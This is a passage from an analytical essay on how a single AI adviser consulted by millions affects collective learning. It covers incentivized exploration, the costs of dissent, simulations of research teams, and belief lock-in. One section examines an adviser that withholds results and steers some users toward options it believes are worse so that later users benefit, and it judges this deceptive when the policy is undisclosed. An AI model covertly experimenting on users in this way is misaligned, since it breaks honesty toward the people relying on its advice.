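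The chemists could instead have asked where their own work would add most. The true answer depends on what their colleagues are doing, and once enough of them have joined method I, the answer is method II. An adviser that everyone consults can answer this unusually well because it knows how many people it has sent to each method. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that real scientists know how their colleagues are divided. Even chemists who cared only about the prize would split six and four if the adviser told them how crowded each method was. In Kitcher's example, then, the adviser could produce the philosopher-monarch's division of labor just by telling the truth.

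A few moral choices work the same way. If a million donors ask which charity does the most good with a small gift and all hear the same name, that charity will soon have more money than it can use well, so honest advice has to take the other donors into account. But for most moral questions, an option doesn't become worse because many people choose it. If siblings ask whether to share the care of their elderly father equally or according to how much time and money each has, the better arrangement is still better after other families have adopted it. Other people can learn from families that try the less promising arrangement, but those families probably do worse. To spread people across the options, the adviser would have to persuade some of them to accept the one it thinks is worse.

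### Getting people to try what looks worse

Economists and computer scientists have studied a well-meaning adviser in this position. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, describes one that can recommend choices but not compel them. People arrive one at a time, and each wants the best result for herself. The adviser sees how every choice turned out, while each person knows only what the adviser tells her.

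Suppose a familiar practice is worth either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances, and a new one is worth 0.5 on average. The familiar practice averages 0.6, so the first person chooses it, and the adviser learns what it is worth. If the adviser passes this on, the next person tries the new practice only if the familiar one turned out to be worth 0.3, which happens half the time.

The adviser can do better by giving only a recommendation and withholding the result. It recommends the new practice whenever the familiar one turned out badly, and slightly less than half the time when the familiar one turned out well. Someone who knows this policy and hears "try the new one" can work out that the familiar practice is then worth just under 0.5 on average, so she follows the advice. The chance that she tries the new practice rises to almost 75 percent, and Slivkins proves that no other policy could raise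 it further. According to *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015), people follow such a policy because any recommendation is much more likely to be the adviser's real opinion than an experiment.

This may not deceive anyone, since the people in the model know that some recommendations are experiments and are still right to follow them. But nearly a third of those who try the new practice give up an old one that the adviser knows is worth 0.9, and they would refuse if it told them so. The adviser uses them to benefit people who ask later. Everyone might still agree to the policy before knowing when their turn would come, since most people come late and gain from it. That seems a fair defense of restaurant recommendations, one of Slivkins's examples, but it is a poor defense of experimenting on a woman who asks whether to move her mother into a nursing home. She almost certainly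 thinks she is getting the adviser's honest opinion about her mother, and if she doesn't know the policy, the adviser is deceiving her.

The method also has practical limits. Slivkins assumes that people calculate correctly, trust the adviser to keep to its policy, do not mind being singled out for an experiment, and know nothing that the adviser does not. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) explains that outside information undermines the whole approach, because the adviser can no longer predict how people will judge its recommendations. For example, a daughter may already have heard from a neighbor how the familiar practice went.

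A more open method controls who sees which results, without hiding the rule. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that shows each person the full results of certain earlier people. The designers choose these people in advance, so nobody can pick results to make an option look good. In the simplest version, early users belong to separate focus groups and see only their own group's results. Chance leads some groups to one option and some to the other, and everyone who comes later sees the results of all the groups. With more layers of groups, the system learns about as fast as one that could order people to experiment.

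These focus groups limit contact as Zollman's cycle does, but only for a while. Some evidence suggests that limiting contact first and increasing it later works well for people too. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports that networks that gradually become denser can do better than any fixed network, because people first explore independently and then pool what they have found. Members of the early groups still see less than the adviser could show them, but they can know this and decline to take part.

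### One learner with a million users

People who follow a short-sighted adviser, one that always recommends what looks best now, go wrong in the same way as the researchers in Zollman's complete network and have even less protection. Those researchers start with different beliefs, so some of them usually try each method in the first round. The adviser's followers all start from its estimates, so they gather a great deal of evidence about the option it already favors and none about the alternatives.

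Suppose that sharing care equally has worked well for 60 percent of a very large number of families, and that sharing it according to means has worked for 22 of the 40 families known to have tried it, or 55 percent. The chance that sharing according to means is actually better is roughly one in four. The adviser recommends equal shares to a million families, and they all try it. Their results give the success rate of equal shares to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But the adviser still has only 40 results for sharing according to means, so the chance that it is recommending the worse arrangement is still about one in four.

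Slivkins shows that in such cases, if each person knows all the earlier results, the chance that nobody ever tries the option they expect to be worse is at least the difference between the two options' expected values. If people expect one option to be worth 0.6 and the other 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, that chance is at least 0.1, and it does not fall as the number of people grows. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes some chance of failure as typical for learners who never explore.

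But the cause of the failure is the adviser's short-sightedness, and an adviser need not be short-sighted. Slivkins analyzes a simple rule for a learner that is willing to explore. It assigns people to the two options at random until the margins of error around the two averages no longer overlap, and then it recommends the winner to everyone. With $T$ people in all and $n$ results for an option, the margin on each side of its average is

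$$\sqrt{2\ln T/n}.$$

With a million families and success rates that differ by ten percentage points, the margins stop overlapping after about 11,000 results for each arrangement. About 11,000 families try the worse arrangement, and about 1,100 of them fail who would have succeeded with the better one. If all million families settled on the worse arrangement, there would be about 100,000 such failures. The total loss under this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of families, so in a large community exploration adds very few failures per family.

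This is the best argument for a single adviser in either model. A million people who each know a few neighbors could hardly arrange such a trial, and most would learn the result late or never. An adviser with a million users could ask for volunteers without deceiving anyone. It could tell them that it thinks equal shares are somewhat better, that few families have tried the alternative, and that others would learn from the results. If one user in forty-five agreed, the trial would have enough people.

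If the adviser does not explore, dissenters can do it instead. Banihashem and colleagues found that a small share of people who are optimistic about untried options prevents most of the loss, provided that everyone sees their results. A shared adviser could pass those results on quickly. Zollman found that stubborn people do best in a dense network. On both accounts, a community with one adviser and a few active dissenters should learn better than a community with the adviser alone. It may also learn better than a community with many dissenters whose results nobody hears about.

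### What dissent costs

Dissenters are often wrong, and their mistakes cause harm. In an invented example, an adviser is right about some practice with probability 0.8, and the wrong practice harms each person who follows it by an amount $d$ in every period. If everyone follows the adviser for $T$ periods, the expected harm per person is $0.2dT$.

Now suppose that 10 percent of people dissent and adopt the other practice, and that comparing the two reveals the truth after $t$ periods, when everyone switches to the right one. Until then, if the adviser is right, the dissenters bear the cost, and if it is wrong, the other 90 percent do. The expected loss per head is

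$$(0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.9)\,dt=0.26\,dt.$$

Dissent is therefore worth having if $t$ is below about $0.77T$. In general, if the adviser is right with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of the community dissents, dissent pays when

$$\frac{t}{T}<\frac{1-p}{ps+(1-p)(1-s)}.$$

The table gives this limit for some other values.

| Chance that the adviser is right | Limit on $t/T$ if 10% dissent | Limit on $t/T$ if 1% dissent |
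|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.51 |

If the adviser is very good, a large group of dissenters has to settle the question quickly. A small group can take much longer, though it may need to because it produces fewer results. In a community of a million people, even 1 percent is 10,000, which is plenty for many questions.

Dissent that never settles anything causes a greater loss than no dissent, $0.26dT$ against $0.2dT$. Usually nobody knows beforehand whether dissent will succeed, so if successful dissent takes a quarter of the whole time, it has to succeed at least 31 percent of the time to be worthwhile. Something similar seems to happen among AI agents. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) compared persistent with temporary dissent in groups of agents built on two language models. With one model, the results fitted the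 principle that temporary dissent helps and permanent dissent harms. The results with the other suggest that even temporary dissent helps only if the agents revise their views rather than merely vary their answers.

The example assumes that people never discover a mistake while they all follow the adviser, but often they will, because a bad practice may cause obvious misery. In that case $T$ is the time they would take to discover the mistake without dissenters, and having 10 percent of people dissent is worthwhile if it shortens $T$ by at least 23 percent. Dissent is therefore most valuable where a harm is hard to see from inside the practice, or where its victims have no way to complain.

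Unequal stakes also change the expected loss. If following mistaken advice does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting good advice, dissent lowers the expected loss from $2dT$ to $1.88dT$, even if the dispute is never settled. But an adviser that took the stakes into account would already have recommended the other practice, so this is mainly a reason to improve the advice. The example doesn't consider who is harmed, either. Dissenters who share their father's care badly may harm him as well as themselves, although he did not choose to dissent.

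### A hundred research teams with one adviser

A way of living, like a research program, usually involves many choices that affect one another. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 research teams that each made 20 linked yes-or-no decisions. In the main results, the value of each decision depended on nine of the others. For example, when a team is developing a drug, the best way to choose a molecule may depend on how patients will take it and what their clinics can store.

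Each team can change only some of its decisions by itself. Each round, it has a 10 percent chance of copying all of its most successful neighbor's decisions. Otherwise it either asks an AI system or tries changing one decision on its own. It keeps a change only if its results improve. The AI system can advise on half of the 20 decisions. In its uniform version, it tells every team to make those decisions the way the most successful team currently does. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the teams with identical ones that had no AI.

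Uniform advice reduced the variety of the teams' practices in every setting, by 25 percent on average. This did no harm when the problem split into two nearly independent halves, because good decisions in the AI system's half were then good whatever a team had decided in the other half. When at least 80 percent of the links between decisions fell within the halves, the teams usually got better results, especially if they used the AI system at low or moderate rates. When 70 percent or less did, the advice brought little or no benefit, and heavy use made results worse.

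The adviser's early results overstated its long-term value. Early in the simulation, teams with the adviser were well ahead whatever their own abilities. Teams that could change only five decisions by themselves kept a small part of this lead, but teams that could change fifteen often ended up worse off than if they had never had an adviser, because between them they could have explored most of the possibilities without it.

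Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes. When all the teams copy the current leader, they settle on its solution before anyone has found a better one, as happens in Zollman's complete network. Teams also waste time on advice that does not suit the rest of what they do, so they have less time to explore.

The simulated adviser only passes on what the leading team does, so a system that could work out untried solutions might do better. But the simulation also makes the adviser look less harmful than it could be in practice. Its teams know at once, and without error, whether advice improves their results, so bad advice wastes only one round. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that real researchers often cannot judge advice in the areas where they most want it. Moral advice is even harder to judge. Someone who cuts off contact with a violent brother may not know for years whether she was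 right to, and the people around her may disagree about what would count as being right. If users adopt bad advice as readily as good advice, uniform advice will harm them more than it harmed the simulated teams.

### Different answers for different people

An adviser could avoid uniformity by varying its answers. In one version of the simulation, the AI system passed on the decisions of a team chosen at random from the top tenth, instead of always using the leading team's. This helped only when the problem split into nearly independent halves. On those problems, varied advice remained beneficial even at high rates of use, and when the halves were completely independent, it did slightly better than advice tailored to each team. On closely connected problems, it failed as uniform advice did, because a randomly chosen recommendation fits a team's other decisions no better than the leading team's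 does.

In the personalized version, the system used all 20 of a team's decisions to recommend the one change, within the half it could advise on, that would most improve that team's results. This helped across a much wider range of problems, and at low rates of use it kept the teams as varied as they would have been without AI, or slightly more so. The benefits grew when teams focused their own exploration on the other half. But the system had complete information about each team and exact predictions of what each change would do. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that their simulated teams have no beliefs that could be wrong, so the simulation cannot show whether personalized advice would strengthen people's prejudices.

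Random answers to moral questions would seem unfair to many people. If two women in the same situation ask whether to report a colleague's fraud, the adviser seems to owe them the same answer. This objection is weaker when the options are nearly equal, since neither woman could complain of getting worse advice, and a little randomness does little harm in any case. If an adviser is 70 percent sure of an answer and gives the other answer to one person in a hundred, the average chance of a wrong answer rises from 30 percent to 30.4 percent. The adviser should still tell the person who gets the other answer what it is doing.

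Personalized moral advice seems more natural, and today's assistants already give it to some extent, because users describe their circumstances. Good advice about an elderly father should depend on his health, how far away his children live and whether they get on. But a community whose members all get different recommendations may still rely on one set of principles. If the adviser gives too little weight to old people's own wishes, it will make the same mistake in a million different recommendations, and the variety will make the mistake harder to notice. The adviser would have to fit its answers to each user's values to vary the principles too, and it would then be hard to distinguish from one that tells people what they want to hear.

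Using several different AI systems might be a more honest way to provide variety of principle. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for this because a dead end that traps one system may not trap another that was built or trained differently. The argument depends on the systems actually being different, but the nine AI judges described earlier were worth only about two independent votes.

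### An adviser that learns from its own followers

A single adviser that learns from its users is partly learning from itself, because its earlier advice has shaped their opinions. This weakens the defence that, by learning from everyone who uses it, the adviser has far more wisdom to draw on than any friend or priest. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model the problem with one adviser and $N-1$ users who all estimate the same quantity. In each round, every user combines a new measurement of her own with the adviser's latest estimate, and the adviser then updates its estimate from the users' combined opinions. Nobody corrects for the adviser's earlier estimates already contained in those opinions, so they all count the same evidence repeatedly and become far too confident.

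Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the adviser gives to each user's stated confidence and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the adviser's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the community settles permanently on a false estimate when

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

Below this threshold, new measurements eventually correct any mistake. Above it, confidence grows faster than evidence arrives, so later measurements have little effect. With 100 users, the system exceeds the threshold if both weights are above 0.1. With a million users, they need only be above 0.001, though Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight when there are more of them.

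The theorem counts any estimate that is not exactly right as false, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If 100 users make independent measurements that are typically off by 10 points, the average of their first measurements alone is typically off by only 1. A community could lock in an estimate that is close enough for any practical purpose. The danger is much greater when the early errors have a common cause. A society that began with a shared prejudice would lock it in and then stop learning from the experience that might have corrected it.

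Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents, standing in for people, repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarized the agents' own opinions. On all four controversial topics, the agents converged near one extreme. However, the agents had no new evidence to consider, and they and the authority were all copies of one small model.

The evidence from real users is mixed. In about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each time a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the theory predicts. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity declined, but only two declined clearly, and they call the evidence preliminary. People may also raise a narrower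 range of moral topics without agreeing more about them. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, cite evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals is becoming less varied in style, but people who write alike may still disagree.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, ask whether better training could solve the problem. In their model, each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of the people they listen to and the output of an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. A majority and a minority mostly listen to their own members, so the majority's evidence already counts for too much. If the majority is three times as large as the minority and gets more than 90 percent of the weight in training, the system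 always makes the final consensus less accurate. Giving the minority extra weight can help, but it can also overcorrect, depending on how separate the groups are.

If the system is retrained quickly, essentially no choice of training weights improves accuracy across the whole range of communities that Acemoglu and colleagues consider. If it is retrained slowly, some choices do, because the system then follows less closely the current opinions that it has helped to form. They also compare one system for everyone with separate systems that each learn about a topic from the people who know it at first hand. The separate systems make the community more accurate than having no AI, and replacing them with one general system makes it less accurate on at least one topic. On moral questions, first-hand knowledge often belongs to the people who suffer under a practice, as it did in Jamaica during apprenticeship.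 Their opinions would have very little influence on an adviser that gave everyone's opinion equal weight.

An adviser could avoid some of the double counting by asking users for their views before giving its own, and learning only from those first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments succeeds more consistently than giving people AI advice. But a user's first answer may reflect advice she took earlier, and she may have stopped thinking much about such questions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes a model in which accurate AI advice leads people to work out less for themselves, which reduces the shared knowledge that the AI system depends on. In the model, the system deteriorates badly only if people sharply reduce their own efforts. This may be less of a risk for moral problems than for most others,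 since people tend to keep worrying about their families whatever advice they have had.

### Quick corrections and open trials

The adviser's defenders can also say that it is easy to correct. Once its developer knows that some advice is wrong, everyone can have better advice the next day, whereas a custom may survive for generations after its critics have won the argument. In the example of the cost of dissent, the whole community switches as soon as the truth is known. This is implausible for most communities but fairly plausible for one with a shared adviser, so such an adviser makes successful dissent more valuable.

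A mistake can be corrected quickly only if somebody discovers it, and few people can if nearly everyone follows the adviser. A mistaken correction would also reach everyone the next day. Acemoglu and colleagues' results seem to count against quick correction too, but their model contains no new evidence after the start, only opinions. The sensible policy is probably to respond quickly to new evidence about how a practice affects people, and slowly to changes in what users believe. This is difficult in ethics, where a change of opinion is sometimes the first sign that people have noticed something.

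An adviser could answer Zollman's objection most directly by proposing experiments. It could tell users which options hardly anyone has tried, recruit volunteers to try them, and publish the results, including the failures. This would work best for questions such as how to share the care of a parent, where the people who bear the risk can agree to it and say afterwards how things went. It would work badly where a trial puts other people at risk or a whole society would have to change at once. People would also have to trust the adviser to report the results fairly, even though it had recommended one of the options itself. Volunteers would have to make a real effort with an arrangement that the adviser had just told them was probably worse, so the best recruits might be families who already disagree with the adviser.
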